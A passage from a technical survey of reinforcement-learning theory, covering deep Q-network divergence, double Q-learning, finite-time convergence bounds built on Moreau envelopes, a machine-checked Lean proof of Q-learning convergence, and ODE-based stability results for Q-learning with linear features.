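where K is the matrix of kernel entries and D is a diagonal matrix containing the share ρ of the data that comes from each pair. To see when this contracts, take two tables whose entries differ by at most Δ. The entry for pair i moves towards its own target by a fraction αK_ii ρ_i, which shrinks the difference by αK_ii ρ_i(1 − γ)Δ. The errors HQ − Q at every other pair j can differ by up to (1 + γ)Δ, and they enter with weight α|K_ij|ρ_j. If αK_ii ρ_i is below 1 for every i, the map therefore contracts in the max norm when

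(1 + γ) Σ |K_ij|ρ_j < (1 − γ)K_ii ρ_i for every i,

with the sum over all j other than i. At γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs on i must be less than about 0.5% of its own. The condition also fails for any pair missing from the data. Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive, and no useful network is likely to satisfy it. It is a sufficient condition, though, so violating it does not prove that the update expands. The kernel also changes during training, and nobody can write out the full matrix for an Atari game. That is why contraction is unverified there, whereas the two-state example is small enough to show that it can fail.

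### Overestimation and double Q-learning

Taking the maximum over actions inflates a network's value estimates, as it does a table's. If 18 actions have equal true values and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate is about 0.18 too high on average. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of this size in every state would make the values about 18 too high.

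*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), by van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver, adapted the two-table method of 2010 to DQN by using the target network as the second table:

y = r + γQ̄(s′, b⋆), where b⋆ is the action with the largest Q_w(s′, b).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" (2016) shows that DQN substantially overestimates values in some Atari games. Choosing the next action with the current network and evaluating it with the target network Q̄ reduces the overestimates and improves scores in several of these games. If the errors of the two networks were independent, Q̄'s estimate for the chosen action would be right on average. But Q̄ is an older copy of the same network, so their errors can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, half of the overestimate remains.

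### Soft divergence on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the deadly triad destabilises deep Q-networks. They varied the rule for computing targets, the number of rewards summed before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network, and how strongly replay favours transitions with large errors. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 games, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each.

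With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in absolute value. "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" uses the term soft divergence for estimates that exceed this bound. Two of the four target rules it compares separate the effect of overestimation from that of the frozen copy of the network. One of them, inverse double Q-learning, selects the action with the frozen copy and evaluates it with the current network, so it corrects overestimation but bootstraps on current values.

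| Target rule | Chooses the next action | Evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (standard DQN) | target network | target network | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

Separating the choice of action from its evaluation nearly halved the rate of soft divergence, and evaluating with the frozen copy lowered it further. These rates average over extreme settings as well as ordinary ones. Double Q-learning showed soft divergence in only 2% of runs with uniform replay, but in 23% with the strongest prioritisation. Bootstrapping later also helped plain Q-learning, for which soft divergence fell from 94% of runs with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. A ten-step target multiplies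 the bootstrapped value by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, but it also includes rewards from actions that the greedy policy might not have chosen.

Values often rose above a million early in training, but they typically came back below 100. No run produced a numerical overflow, which was the test for unbounded divergence. That test is lenient because single-precision numbers overflow only beyond about 3 × 10³⁸. The return to plausible values is therefore better evidence of stability than the absence of overflow. The threshold of 100 for soft divergence is also lenient. In the 2015 experiments, average predicted values on Space Invaders and Seaquest stayed below about 11, so predictions for games like these could be several times too high without counting as soft divergence.

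A variant of the two-state example shows how a recovery can happen. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed the estimates from w and 2w to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), where the algorithm also learns u. In their simulation the values first grew and then converged to zero. The average updates at γ = 0.9 explain why. They raise u while it is below 3, and raise it faster when w is large. A larger u makes the two features more nearly equal, and once u exceeds about 2.35, w shrinks on average. The growth in w thus changes the features until the growth stops, which is impossible with fixed features. The example does not establish that Atari networks recover for the same reason.

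Runs with inflated values usually scored worse. Some plain Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with values around 1,000, probably because the actions were ranked in roughly the right order. The best single setting used the plain Q-learning target with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Plain Q-learning had the highest rate of soft divergence, but it did no harm when combined with long returns.

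### Errors in small environments with known answers

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight small environments where they could compute Q⋆ exactly. They ran the outer loop as separate regressions, each fitted to targets from a fixed previous network, and added sources of error one at a time. In the version with the fewest sources of error, they fitted the network to the exact HQ̄ at every state-action pair, without sampling.

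"Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms" (2019) counted a run as divergent when its largest value grew beyond ten times that of Q⋆. Only 0.9% of the experiments with function approximation diverged. Small networks often settled far from the best approximation to Q⋆ that they could represent, because they also had to represent the intermediate targets. Larger networks came closer and performed better, even though they overfitted more when data were scarce.

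Fu and colleagues also tested whether moving targets cause instability. They replaced the target HQ̄ with the mixture αHQ̄ + (1 − α)Q̄, which contracts more slowly when α < 1, with factor 1 − α(1 − γ). The full update, α = 1, was usually fastest and best, and slower targets helped slightly only for the two smallest networks. Changes in the sampling distribution hardly correlated with performance, and distributions that covered state-action pairs more evenly did better.

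This does not show that a target network is unnecessary, because even at α = 1 the target stays frozen until the regression finishes, whereas plain Q-learning changes it after every gradient step. The same difference may explain a disagreement about network size. For plain Q-learning, van Hasselt and colleagues found more soft divergence in larger networks (67%) than in small ones (53%). For double Q-learning, which uses frozen values, the rate was about 10% at every size.

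In both experiments, values rarely grew without limit, which one would not expect from the linear counterexamples. But these results do not rule out large errors. Under the criterion used in one experiment, a value ten times the optimum would be classed as stable, and under the criterion used in the other, temporary growth to a million was not classed as unbounded.

### Changing how the network generalises

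Achiam and colleagues computed the kernel K for randomly initialised networks with one to four hidden layers, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated-robot tasks. The influence between different pairs, relative to a pair's influence on itself, grew with depth but had no clear relation to width. This influence was strongest in networks with rectified linear units, the most common kind, and much weaker in networks with sine units.

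They then designed an algorithm, PreQN, to cancel this influence within each minibatch. It solves a system of linear equations before each update so that, to a first approximation, each sampled value moves towards its own target by the same fraction of its error, as in tabular Q-learning. If the step still moves the values in the wrong direction, the algorithm shortens it.

PreQN learned stably on five simulated-robot tasks without a target network. Its scores were comparable to those of two leading methods, TD3 and SAC, higher on some tasks and lower on others, but it took over 50% longer to compute than SAC. With rectified linear units, PreQN still diverged occasionally, and a smaller learning rate fixed this but reduced performance. PreQN corrects each update only for the state-action pairs in the minibatch, not for its effect on other pairs, including those that will supply the next targets.

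## 2020 to 2026: one finite-time proof for both algorithms

The sharp sample bounds for Q-learning use special features of the Bellman optimality operator, such as monotonicity, so they do not apply to gradient descent. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2020) proves a looser bound that covers both algorithms because it needs only a contraction in some norm.

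Earlier finite-time bounds held for a contraction in any norm if the noise variance had a fixed upper limit. If the variance could grow with the iterate, the proofs required a contraction in the Euclidean norm. These bounds did not cover algorithms such as V-trace, which evaluates a policy from another policy's data and caps the probability ratios that correct for the difference. Its operator contracts in the max norm, but nobody had shown that its iterates stay bounded. Chen and colleagues gave the first convergence rate for V-trace, in the synchronous case.

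### Smoothing the max norm

To get a convergence rate, we want a Lyapunov function that falls on average by an amount proportional to α, with noise adding only an amount proportional to α². The squared Euclidean distance has both properties for gradient descent on a strongly convex objective. For Q-learning, the squared max norm has only the first property, because noise can raise it by an amount proportional to α. In the earlier example, noise raised the larger of two tied errors by α/2 on average.

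The cause is that ½‖x‖∞² has no gradient where two entries tie for the largest absolute value. A function is L-smooth in a given norm if it satisfies the descent lemma with that norm in place of the Euclidean one. For such a function, zero-mean noise averages out of the lemma's linear term and contributes only through the squared term, which is of order α².

Chen and colleagues therefore replace the squared norm by its generalised Moreau envelope,

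M(x) = min over u of { ½‖u‖_c² + (1/(2θ))‖x − u‖_s² }.

Here ‖·‖_c is the norm in which the operator contracts, ‖·‖_s is a norm whose square is smooth, and θ > 0 is a constant. The minimisation splits x into a part u, measured in the contraction norm, and a remainder x − u, measured in the smooth norm. A small θ gives the remainder a large weight, so u stays close to x.

The envelope M is convex, and at each point x a smooth function touches it from above, so it has no kinks. Let u attain the minimum that defines M(x). Since u is also a candidate at any other point y, M(y) is at most ½‖u‖_c² + ‖y − u‖_s²/(2θ), with equality at y = x. This bound is the smooth function that touches M at x. If ½‖·‖_s² is L-smooth, M is L/θ-smooth.

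The envelope is also close to the original function. Suppose a‖x‖_s ≤ ‖x‖_c ≤ b‖x‖_s for all x. For every u, the triangle inequality gives ‖x‖_c ≤ ‖u‖_c + b‖x − u‖_s, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

‖x‖_c² ≤ (1 + θb²)(‖u‖_c² + ‖x − u‖_s²/θ).

The smallest value of the last bracket is 2M(x), so M(x) is at least ½‖x‖_c²/(1 + θb²). Substituting u = x/(1 + θa²) shows that M(x) is at most ½‖x‖_c²/(1 + θa²). Both bounds approach ½‖x‖_c² as θ tends to zero. M is also half the square of a norm, written ‖·‖_M below.

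For two entries that both have error 1, with independent noise of +1 or −1 in each, take θ = 0.1 and the Euclidean norm for smoothing. When the entries are positive and nearly equal, the envelope is

M = s²/(2 + θ) + d²/θ,

where s is their average and d is half their difference. The parabola d²/θ has replaced the kink. The noise now raises M by about 5.2α² on average. At α = 0.01 that is 0.0005, compared with 0.005 for the squared max norm, and at α = 0.001 the ratio is about 100.

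The choice of smoothing norm determines how the bound depends on the size of the table. With n entries, the Euclidean norm can be √n times the max norm, which is 1,000 times for a million entries. The ℓ_p norm, (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), is at most n^(1/p) times the max norm, and half its square is (p − 1)-smooth. With p = 2 log n, n^(1/p) is √e ≈ 1.65 for every n, and p − 1 is only 27 for a million entries. The bound therefore depends on n through log n, whereas earlier bounds for Q-learning with a constant step grew like n². Newer algorithms have since been analyzed the same way, and *V-SHARE* (2026), for example, uses this p in a proof about an advantage-based method.

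### Drift, noise and discretisation

Let z = x − x⋆ be the current error and z′ the error after one update with step size α. Smoothness gives

M(z′) ≤ M(z) + α⟨∇M(z), F̄(x) − x⟩ + α⟨∇M(z), F(x, Y) − F̄(x)⟩ + (Lα²/(2θ))‖F(x, Y) − x‖_s².

The first inner product is the drift, the effect of an exact update. Since M is half a squared norm, ⟨∇M(z), z⟩ = ‖z‖_M², and ⟨∇M(z), v⟩ ≤ ‖z‖_M‖v‖_M for any v. Writing F̄(x) − x as (F̄(x) − x⋆) − z therefore gives

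⟨∇M(z), F̄(x) − x⟩ ≤ ‖z‖_M‖F̄(x) − x⋆‖_M − ‖z‖_M².

F̄ contracts by a factor κ in ‖·‖_c. Converting the bound to ‖·‖_M multiplies this factor by r = √((1 + θb²)/(1 + θa²)), so ‖F̄(x) − x⋆‖_M ≤ κr‖z‖_M. The drift term is then at most −2α(1 − κr)M(z), which is negative if κr < 1. This holds for small enough θ because r tends to 1 as θ tends to 0. The proof uses only the distance from F̄(x) to x⋆, so F̄ only needs to be a pseudo-contraction.

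The second inner product is the noise. With independent samples, its average given the past is zero.

The last term combines the error of taking a finite step with the size of the noise. The length of F(x, Y) − x grows at most linearly with x, so this term is at most α²(C₁M(z) + C₂) for some constants. When α is small, half of the drift outweighs C₁α²M(z). Writing φ = 1 − κr, we get

E[M(z′)] ≤ (1 − φα)E[M(z)] + C₂α².

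This inequality is a special case of the one in the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. The theorem only shows convergence in the limit, but applying the special case repeatedly gives an explicit bound after any number of steps.

### Rates for different step sizes

Chen and Maguluri work out the result for steps of α/(k + h)^z, where h is large enough to make the first step small. The table shows how the two parts of the mean-square bound depend on the step count k, without constants:

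| Step size at step k | Part from the starting error | Part from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| α | (1 − φα)ᵏ | does not shrink, proportional to α |
| α/(k + h), with α > 1/φ | k^(−φα) | 1/k |
| α/(k + h), with α < 1/φ | k^(−φα) | k^(−φα) |
| α/(k + h)^z, with 0 < z < 1 | exp(−φαk^(1−z)/(1 − z)) | 1/k^z |

Steps proportional to 1/k give the best rate, but only when α is above 1/φ. When α equals 1/φ, the rate is log(k)/k. Steps with z < 1 give a slower rate of 1/k^z, but that rate does not depend on α, so they are safer for a user who cannot estimate φ.

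### The theorem applied to gradient descent

For a strongly convex, smooth objective, the gradient step is a contraction in the Euclidean norm. This norm is already smooth, so the envelope is ½‖x‖₂²/(1 + θ), a multiple of the usual Lyapunov function. Then r = 1 and φ = 1 − κ, which equals ησ when η ≤ 2/(σ + L).

The learning rate is β = ηα, so the threshold α > 1/φ becomes ηα > 1/σ. On the flat objective ½ · 0.01x², 1/σ is 100, which is why steps of 1/k converged so slowly there. The bound has no separate factor for the number of parameters, although the noise may grow with that number.

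Neural network training generally lies outside this theorem, because its gradient step need not contract in any norm.

### The theorem applied to Q-learning

For Q-learning with one step size for the whole table, the contraction factor in the max norm is κ = 1 − D(1 − γ), where D is the share of updates that goes to the least frequently updated state-action pair. In the three-entry example with equal sampling, κ is 0.967.

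Because the theorem is so general, its guarantees are loose for this example. With p = 2 log 3 ≈ 2.2 and θ = 0.056, the smoothing halves the drift, so φ falls from 1/30 to 1/60. The theorem then applies only to constant steps up to about 0.000015, and it bounds the long-run mean-square error by about 28 million times α. Only the entry for "try" has random targets, and its actual error is about 2.4α. According to the bound, reaching a mean-square error of 0.01 would take trillions of updates, but a fixed step of 0.002 should reach it in about 100,000.

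The general sample bound is loose for the same reasons. To keep φ positive, θ must be no larger than roughly D(1 − γ), which makes the curvature of the envelope at least of order 1/(D(1 − γ)). Dividing by φ to get the long-run error contributes the same factor again. The proof also bounds the noise by the squared size of Q⋆, of order 1/(1 − γ)², instead of by its variance. For an error of ε, the step size must therefore be of order ε²D²(1 − γ)⁴, up to a logarithm. Since the starting error needs about 1/(D(1 − γ)α) updates to fade, the total is of order

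1/(D³(1 − γ)⁵ε²).

The best bound for ordinary Q-learning has D and (1 − γ)⁴ where the general bound has D³ and (1 − γ)⁵. With 100 equally common pairs and γ = 0.99, the general bound is a million times larger. Chen and Maguluri attribute the gap to the theorem's generality, since its proof doesn't use properties specific to Q-learning, such as the fact that the Q-table stays bounded.

A loose bound can still help to compare settings within one algorithm. *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning …* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to temporal-difference learning that adds up m observed rewards before it bootstraps. Its sample bound depends on m through the factor m/(1 − γᵐ)². At γ = 0.9 this is 100 for m = 1, about 24 for m = 10 and about 100 again for m = 100. The bound is smallest when m is roughly 1/log(1/γ), close to the effective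 horizon. This may explain why intermediate values of m succeed in experiments, but it is only an upper bound, and a proof would also need a matching lower bound.

### Data from a trajectory

Along a trajectory, the average of the noise term is no longer zero, because the current iterate and the next sample both depend on recent history. The 2021 paper handles this by replacing the current iterate in the noise term with the one from t steps earlier, which creates two errors.

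Conditioning on everything up to t steps ago leaves two errors. The first is the distance the iterate has moved since then, which is of order αt. The second is the remaining bias of the current sample, whose conditional distribution differs from the long-run distribution by at most Cρᵗ, for some C and some ρ < 1. The update multiplies both errors by α. If t is about log(1/α)/log(1/ρ), their total is of order α² log(1/α), which is still smaller than the drift. For ρ = 0.9, C = 1 and α = 0.001, t is 66 steps, in which the iterate moves by roughly 0.066 times the typical size of an update.

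The bound therefore keeps its form, except that it holds only after t steps and its noise term gains a factor of t. For asynchronous Q-learning, the number of samples is again of order 1/(D³(1 − γ)⁵ε²), times log²(1/ε).

This argument requires the trajectory's distribution to converge, which excludes periodic processes such as a chain that alternates between two states, even though the noise in that chain still averages out. The Poisson equation covers this case. Its solution is a function ĥ of the state such that the noise in each state equals ĥ there minus the average of ĥ over the next state. If the noise in the alternating chain is +1 in one state and −1 in the other, ĥ is ½ and −½. Each noise term then equals ĥ(now) − ĥ(next), so all but the first and last values of ĥ cancel in a running sum. Random transitions add a martingale-difference remainder, which the earlier methods can handle.

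*Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise* (2024) gives a bound for Q-learning that allows periodic chains. The bound has the same powers of D and 1 − γ, but one factor of log(1/ε) instead of two.

### Exploration that follows the estimates

These trajectory bounds assume a fixed behaviour policy. When the policy depends on the current Q-table, each update also changes the process that generates the data. The pseudo-contraction that Liu and colleagues found controls the drift, because Q⋆ is the fixed point however often each state-action pair is visited, but the noise requires a new argument.

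Liu and colleagues compare the real trajectory with an imaginary one that follows the same path until t steps ago and then keeps the policy of that moment. The earlier argument applies to the imaginary trajectory. The two stay close if a small change in the Q-table changes the action probabilities only slightly. The paper therefore uses an ε-softmax policy, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). For step sizes proportional to 1/k with a large enough constant, the mean-square error falls like log(k)/k.

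This comparison breaks down when actions are chosen greedily. Suppose two actions have nearly equal estimates. A change of 0.01 in their difference moves the softmax probability of choosing the first by at most 0.0025. Under ε-greedy exploration, the same change can alter which action has the highest estimate, and the probability then jumps by 1 − ε. Smaller step sizes do not shrink this jump, so the imaginary trajectory may soon separate from the real one. Chen and Maguluri list a general theory of such jumps as an open problem. When each pair has its own step sizes, only the rate is in doubt, since the 1994 theorem already gives almost-sure convergence for ε-greedy exploration that visits every pair infinitely often.

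Liu and colleagues keep ε fixed, so the learner keeps taking some random actions. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets exploration fade, which makes D tend to zero and the contraction factor tend to 1. It proves almost-sure convergence and bounds the regret, which is the total value lost over N steps compared with acting optimally, scaled by 1 − γ.

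Their results for pure softmax exploration, without a share of random actions, require exploration to fade very slowly. The policy divides the Q-values by a temperature of 1/(b log k). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the convergence theorem requires b < 1/600. The temperature is then above 43 even after a million steps, so the learner chooses an action worth 10 less than the best about 80% as often as the best one. The regret bound requires b ≤ 1/800. If the smallest gap between the best and another action is 10, this bound grows almost linearly, like N^0.994.

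Adding a share of random actions that shrinks over time gives a regret bound close to N^0.9, regardless of the gaps in value between actions. Singh and colleagues describe this as the first sublinear bound for Q-learning without a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Methods with such bonuses achieve a √N bound. At a million steps, ignoring constants, N^0.9 is about 250,000 and √N is 1,000.

The policy in this result mixes random actions with a softmax whose temperature falls like k^(−e), for some e below 0.05. Singh and colleagues say that it behaves like ε-greedy. After a million steps, however, the temperature is still above 0.5, so the softmax part chooses the best action less than three times as often as an action worth 0.5 less. The theorem therefore does not settle the case of true greedy switching.

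### Bounds that hold for most runs

A mean-square bound limits the average squared error over runs, but a single run may do much worse. Markov's inequality converts such a bound into one that holds except with probability δ, but the result is weak, because reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% makes the guaranteed error ten times larger. If the bound has a sub-Gaussian tail, its square grows like log(1/δ), and the same reduction in δ makes the guaranteed error only 1.4 times larger.

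Chen and Maguluri outline a proof of this kind that they wrote with Zubeldia in 2025. It tracks the average of exp(λM) instead of the average of M, with λ proportional to 1/α, and uses it to build a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a process ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting mean is at most δ, so the resulting bound holds at all times simultaneously. For Q-learning with independent samples, the squared error falls like 1/k up to logarithmic factors, with the same D³(1 − γ)⁵ in the denominator. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Qian and colleagues, covers Markovian noise.

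These tails get heavier when the noise grows with the iterate. With probability δ, roughly the first log₂(1/δ) coin tosses all push the iterate the same way. If each push enlarges the iterate in proportion to its size, steps of α/(k + h) can magnify it by about (1 + log₂(1/δ)/h)^c, where c depends on α and the strength of the noise. The squared error then scales with a power of log(1/δ) whose exponent may exceed 1. Chen, Maguluri and Zubeldia proved that, in general, no step-size sequence chosen independently of δ avoids this.

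Noise with infinite variance is a separate difficulty, because the mean-square error may be infinite. Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia addressed it for Markovian noise in 2026. Neither problem arises in tabular Q-learning with bounded rewards, because the table stays bounded and so does the noise.

### A proof without the envelope

Chandak (2026), in *Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation*, reached the same rates in July 2026 without smoothing the norm. The idea is to average the noise before measuring anything. Let wₖ be the noise at step k, and define

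ξₖ₊₁ = (1 − αₖ)ξₖ + αₖwₖ, starting from ξ₀ = 0, and yₖ = xₖ − ξₖ.

Subtracting the two recursions removes the noise:

yₖ₊₁ = (1 − αₖ)yₖ + αₖF̄(xₖ).

Since xₖ and yₖ differ by ξₖ, the contraction gives

‖yₖ₊₁ − x⋆‖ ≤ (1 − (1 − κ)αₖ)‖yₖ − x⋆‖ + αₖκ‖ξₖ‖

in whatever norm F̄ contracts. The largest entry causes no trouble here because the inequality contains no fresh noise. What remains is to bound ξₖ, a weighted average of zero-mean terms, whose square is of order α log n in the max norm.

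Jaakkola and colleagues split the error in the same way in 1993, and Wainwright's 2019 proof also averages the noise separately. Chandak takes the construction from work by Bravo and Cominetti on operators that do not contract, and adds an induction to handle noise that grows with the iterate. For steps of order 1/((1 − κ)k), the mean-square error is at most of order σ² log(n)/((1 − κ)³k), where σ measures the size of the noise. This matches the bound from the envelope proof.

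The shorter proof also overestimates the error. In the three-entry example with synchronous updates and α = 0.01, the averaged noise in "try" has a typical size of 0.12. The inequality allows the contraction to magnify this noise by up to 1/(1 − κ) = 10, to about 1.2, but the actual error is about 0.16. The bound is loose because it treats noise in one entry as returning in full at the next step, although half the transitions after "try" lead to B, whose value carries no noise.

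Chandak also obtained a sub-Gaussian tail bound for noise that grows with the iterate. The impossibility result does not apply because the step sizes depend on δ. Specifically, h grows like log(1/δ), which keeps the factor (1 + log₂(1/δ)/h)^c bounded, so the user has to choose the confidence level before the run starts. With fixed h, the bound holds only from about step log(1/δ) onwards.

### A machine-checked proof

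Convergence proofs of this kind have a history of errors. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed paper on another reinforcement learning algorithm, with an erratum that withdrew a main result, and a textbook with a major gap that was repaired in the second edition. In November 2025, Zhang published a proof that Q-learning converges, written in Lean 4 so that a computer can check every step.

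Suppose a finite decision process has a discount factor below 1, and a fixed behaviour policy generates an aperiodic chain of state-action pairs that can reach every pair from every other. If the step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, the Q-table converges to Q⋆ with probability 1.

This version of Q-learning uses one step size for the whole table, as most implementations do. Earlier projects had checked Dvoretzky's theorem in other proof languages, but applying it here also requires a proof that the step sizes used to update each state-action pair have an infinite sum, and that proof was missing.

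Zhang uses ½‖Q − Q⋆‖_p² for a large p instead of the envelope. The drift is negative when κn^(1/p) < 1, where κ is the contraction factor and n is the number of state-action pairs. The three-entry example requires p above 32, and 1,000 equally common pairs with γ = 0.99 require p of about 700,000. A p that large would make an explicit rate useless, but it causes no problem in a proof about the limit.

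To handle Markovian noise, Zhang follows Qian and colleagues and looks at the table only at selected times. The updates between two of these times form a block, and the block's total step size b plays the role of α. Given the table at the start of a block, most of the noise in the block has zero mean, and the rest must be of order b². Part of the rest is the bias of the first few samples, which is of order t^(−ν) at time t, so b must be at least of order t^(−ν/2). The step sizes between times t and 2t add up to about t^(1−ν), so the values of b² in that period add up to at least t^(1−3ν/2). The sum over all such periods is finite only if ν > 2/3, so this limit comes from the method and not from Q-learning.

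With independent samples, the checked theorem allows any fixed sequence of steps that satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions. For trajectories, it does not cover steps of 1/t, although Qian and colleagues had proved that case on paper. It also does not cover ν between ½ and 2/3, convergence rates, changing behaviour policies or per-pair step sizes. The three-entry example does not meet the condition on the chain, because a trajectory that reaches B never returns to A.

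Much of the work went into steps that a paper would state in one line. The formula for the average of a future sample given the past took about 1,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the project. The same framework gave a checked proof for temporal-difference learning with linear features and a fixed policy, the setting of the 1997 theorem.

### The two algorithms side by side

The table sets the strongly convex case of stochastic gradient descent beside tabular Q-learning with one step size for the whole table.

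| | Stochastic gradient descent | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average operator | One gradient step, x − η∇J(x) | HQ blended with Q, weighted by how often each pair occurs |
| Norm and contraction factor | Euclidean, max(\|1 − ησ\|, \|1 − ηL\|) | Max norm, 1 − D(1 − γ) |
| Lyapunov function | Squared Euclidean distance, or the objective J | Moreau envelope of the squared max norm, or the squared ℓ_p norm for large p |
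| Noise | Zero mean given the past; variance may grow with the squared distance | Zero mean for independent samples, Markovian along a trajectory; may grow with the table |
| Sampling | Random examples, drawn independently | Every pair must recur; for rates on a trajectory, a behaviour policy that is fixed or changes smoothly with the table |
| Conclusion for a constant step | Mean-square error of order α, with no separate factor for dimension | Mean-square error of order α log(n) for independent samples, with a further factor of log(1/α) on a trajectory |
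| Conclusion for suitable 1/k steps | Mean-square error of order 1/k | Order 1/k for independent samples, log(k)/k on a trajectory |
| Without the contraction | J still decreases on average, and gradients tend to zero for smooth J | No objective to fall back on |

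## 2021 to 2026: when Q-learning with linear features is stable

The finite-time theorem needs an average operator that contracts. Q-learning with linear features generally has no such operator, and its weights may not stay bounded. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) uses the differential-equation method to derive the standard test for proving boundedness.

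### Rescaling at infinity

Write f(x) = F̄(x) − x for the average update, so that the associated equation is dx/dt = f(x). Far from the origin, only the part of f that grows in proportion to x matters. The test isolates this part by taking the limit

f∞(x) = lim f(cx)/c as c → ∞.

Borkar and Meyn assume the following:

- The function f changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in x, and the limit f∞ exists.
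- The origin is a stable equilibrium of dx/dt = f∞(x), and solutions that start near it tend to it.
- The noise has mean zero given the past, and its variance is at most a multiple of 1 + ‖x‖².
- The step sizes are fixed in advance and satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

The iterates are then bounded with probability 1. If dx/dt = f(x) also has a single equilibrium that is stable and attracts every solution, the iterates converge to it.

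The proof splits time into windows, as in the differential-equation method, and divides the iterates in each window by the length of the window's first iterate. If that length is large and the window is late enough for the noise to be negligible, the rescaled iterates start at length 1 and nearly follow the flow of f∞. Over a long enough window, the flow shrinks the length to at most ¼, so the original iterates are at most half as long at the end of the window as at the start.

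For tabular Q-learning, f(Q) = HQ − Q, and f(cQ)/c contains the rewards divided by c. As c → ∞, the rewards vanish, leaving the average update for the same process with no rewards. Its Bellman operator still contracts by the factor γ, and its fixed point is the zero table, so the largest entry decays at a rate of at least 1 − γ. This argument replaces the first stage of Tsitsiklis's proof. Borkar and Meyn also used the test to give the first proof that asynchronous average-reward Q-learning converges.

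The test correctly fails for the recursion based on −x³, which diverged from a start of 2, because f(cx)/c = −c²x³ has no limit as c grows. It also fails for the two-state example with estimates w and 2w, under equal sampling, when γ exceeds 5/6. The average update in that example is a positive multiple of w, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Adding rewards would not change f∞.

The 2000 theorem requires martingale-difference noise, but the noise along a trajectory is generally not of this kind when states share weights. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) extends the test to Markovian noise under checkable conditions. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, by Borkar, Meyn and co-authors (2021, journal version 2025), also gives convergence rates. With steps of k^(−z)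 for z between ½ and 1, the mean-square error divided by the step size tends to a finite limit, and averaging the iterates gives a mean-square error of order 1/k.

### An exploration rule that keeps the weights bounded

In *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023), Meyn applied the test to Q-learning with linear features and a behaviour policy that follows the current estimates. The journal version, *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2024.

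With probability ε, the rule draws an action from a fixed distribution. Otherwise it picks action a with probability proportional to exp(κ(w)Q_w(s, a)), where

κ(w) = κ₀/‖w‖ if ‖w‖ ≥ 1, and κ(w) = κ₀ otherwise.

Liu and colleagues use this form, and Meyn uses a smooth variant. κ(w) is an inverse temperature, so a large value makes the choice nearly greedy. Suppose κ₀ = 20, the weight vector has length 10, and two actions differ in estimated value by 1. Then κ(w) is 2, and the rule favours the better action by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. If the weights grow a hundredfold, the difference becomes 100 and κ(w) falls to 0.02, so the odds stay the same.

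A softmax with constant κ would become greedier as the weights grew. In the limit it would switch abruptly whenever two actions tied, and f would change too sharply for the theorem. With the adaptive temperature, multiplying large weights by a constant changes neither the policy nor the long-run distribution of the data, so the limit f∞ exists and is well behaved.

A short calculation shows why the limiting flow points inwards. Fix w and draw a pair (s, a) from the long-run distribution of the policy at w. Let q be the root-mean-square value of Q_w(s, a), and m that of max_b Q_w(s, b). The next state s′ has the same distribution as s, so m describes it too. Without rewards, the inner product of w with the average update is

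E[Q_w(s, a)(γ max_b Q_w(s′, b) − Q_w(s, a))] ≤ γmq − q².

If the rule were exactly ε-greedy, it would take the best-looking action at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, so q² ≥ (1 − ε)m². The right-hand side is then at most

−(1 − γ/√(1 − ε))q²,

which is negative for ε < 1 − γ². This is the 1997 argument for evaluating a policy from its own data, with an allowance for the random actions. A large κ₀ keeps the softmax close enough to greedy for the argument to survive. The random actions must not disappear altogether, because they ensure that q² is at least a constant multiple of ‖w‖².

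Meyn's theorem states a stricter limit,

ε < (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²),

which is 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and 0.01% at γ = 0.99. The states and actions must be finite. Under purely random actions, the process must have a unique long-run distribution, and the features must be linearly independent on the data. For each such ε and any large enough κ₀, every run eventually stays within one fixed distance of the origin.

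The projected Bellman equation then also has at least one solution. The average update points inwards far from the origin, so a small enough step along it maps some large convex region into itself. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and the average update is zero there. Meyn proved only that a solution exists for exact ε-greedy exploration, provided the policy may break ties at random.

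### Why the counterexamples do not contradict the theorem

In the divergence examples of the 1990s, the algorithm samples each state at a fixed frequency regardless of the weights, but under Meyn's rule, changing the weights changes the data. The two-state process with the actions "advance" and "reset" shows the effect. With random actions and γ = 0.9, the process had no solution when every "advance" earned R = 1, and two solutions, −0.6 and 7.5, when it earned R = −1.

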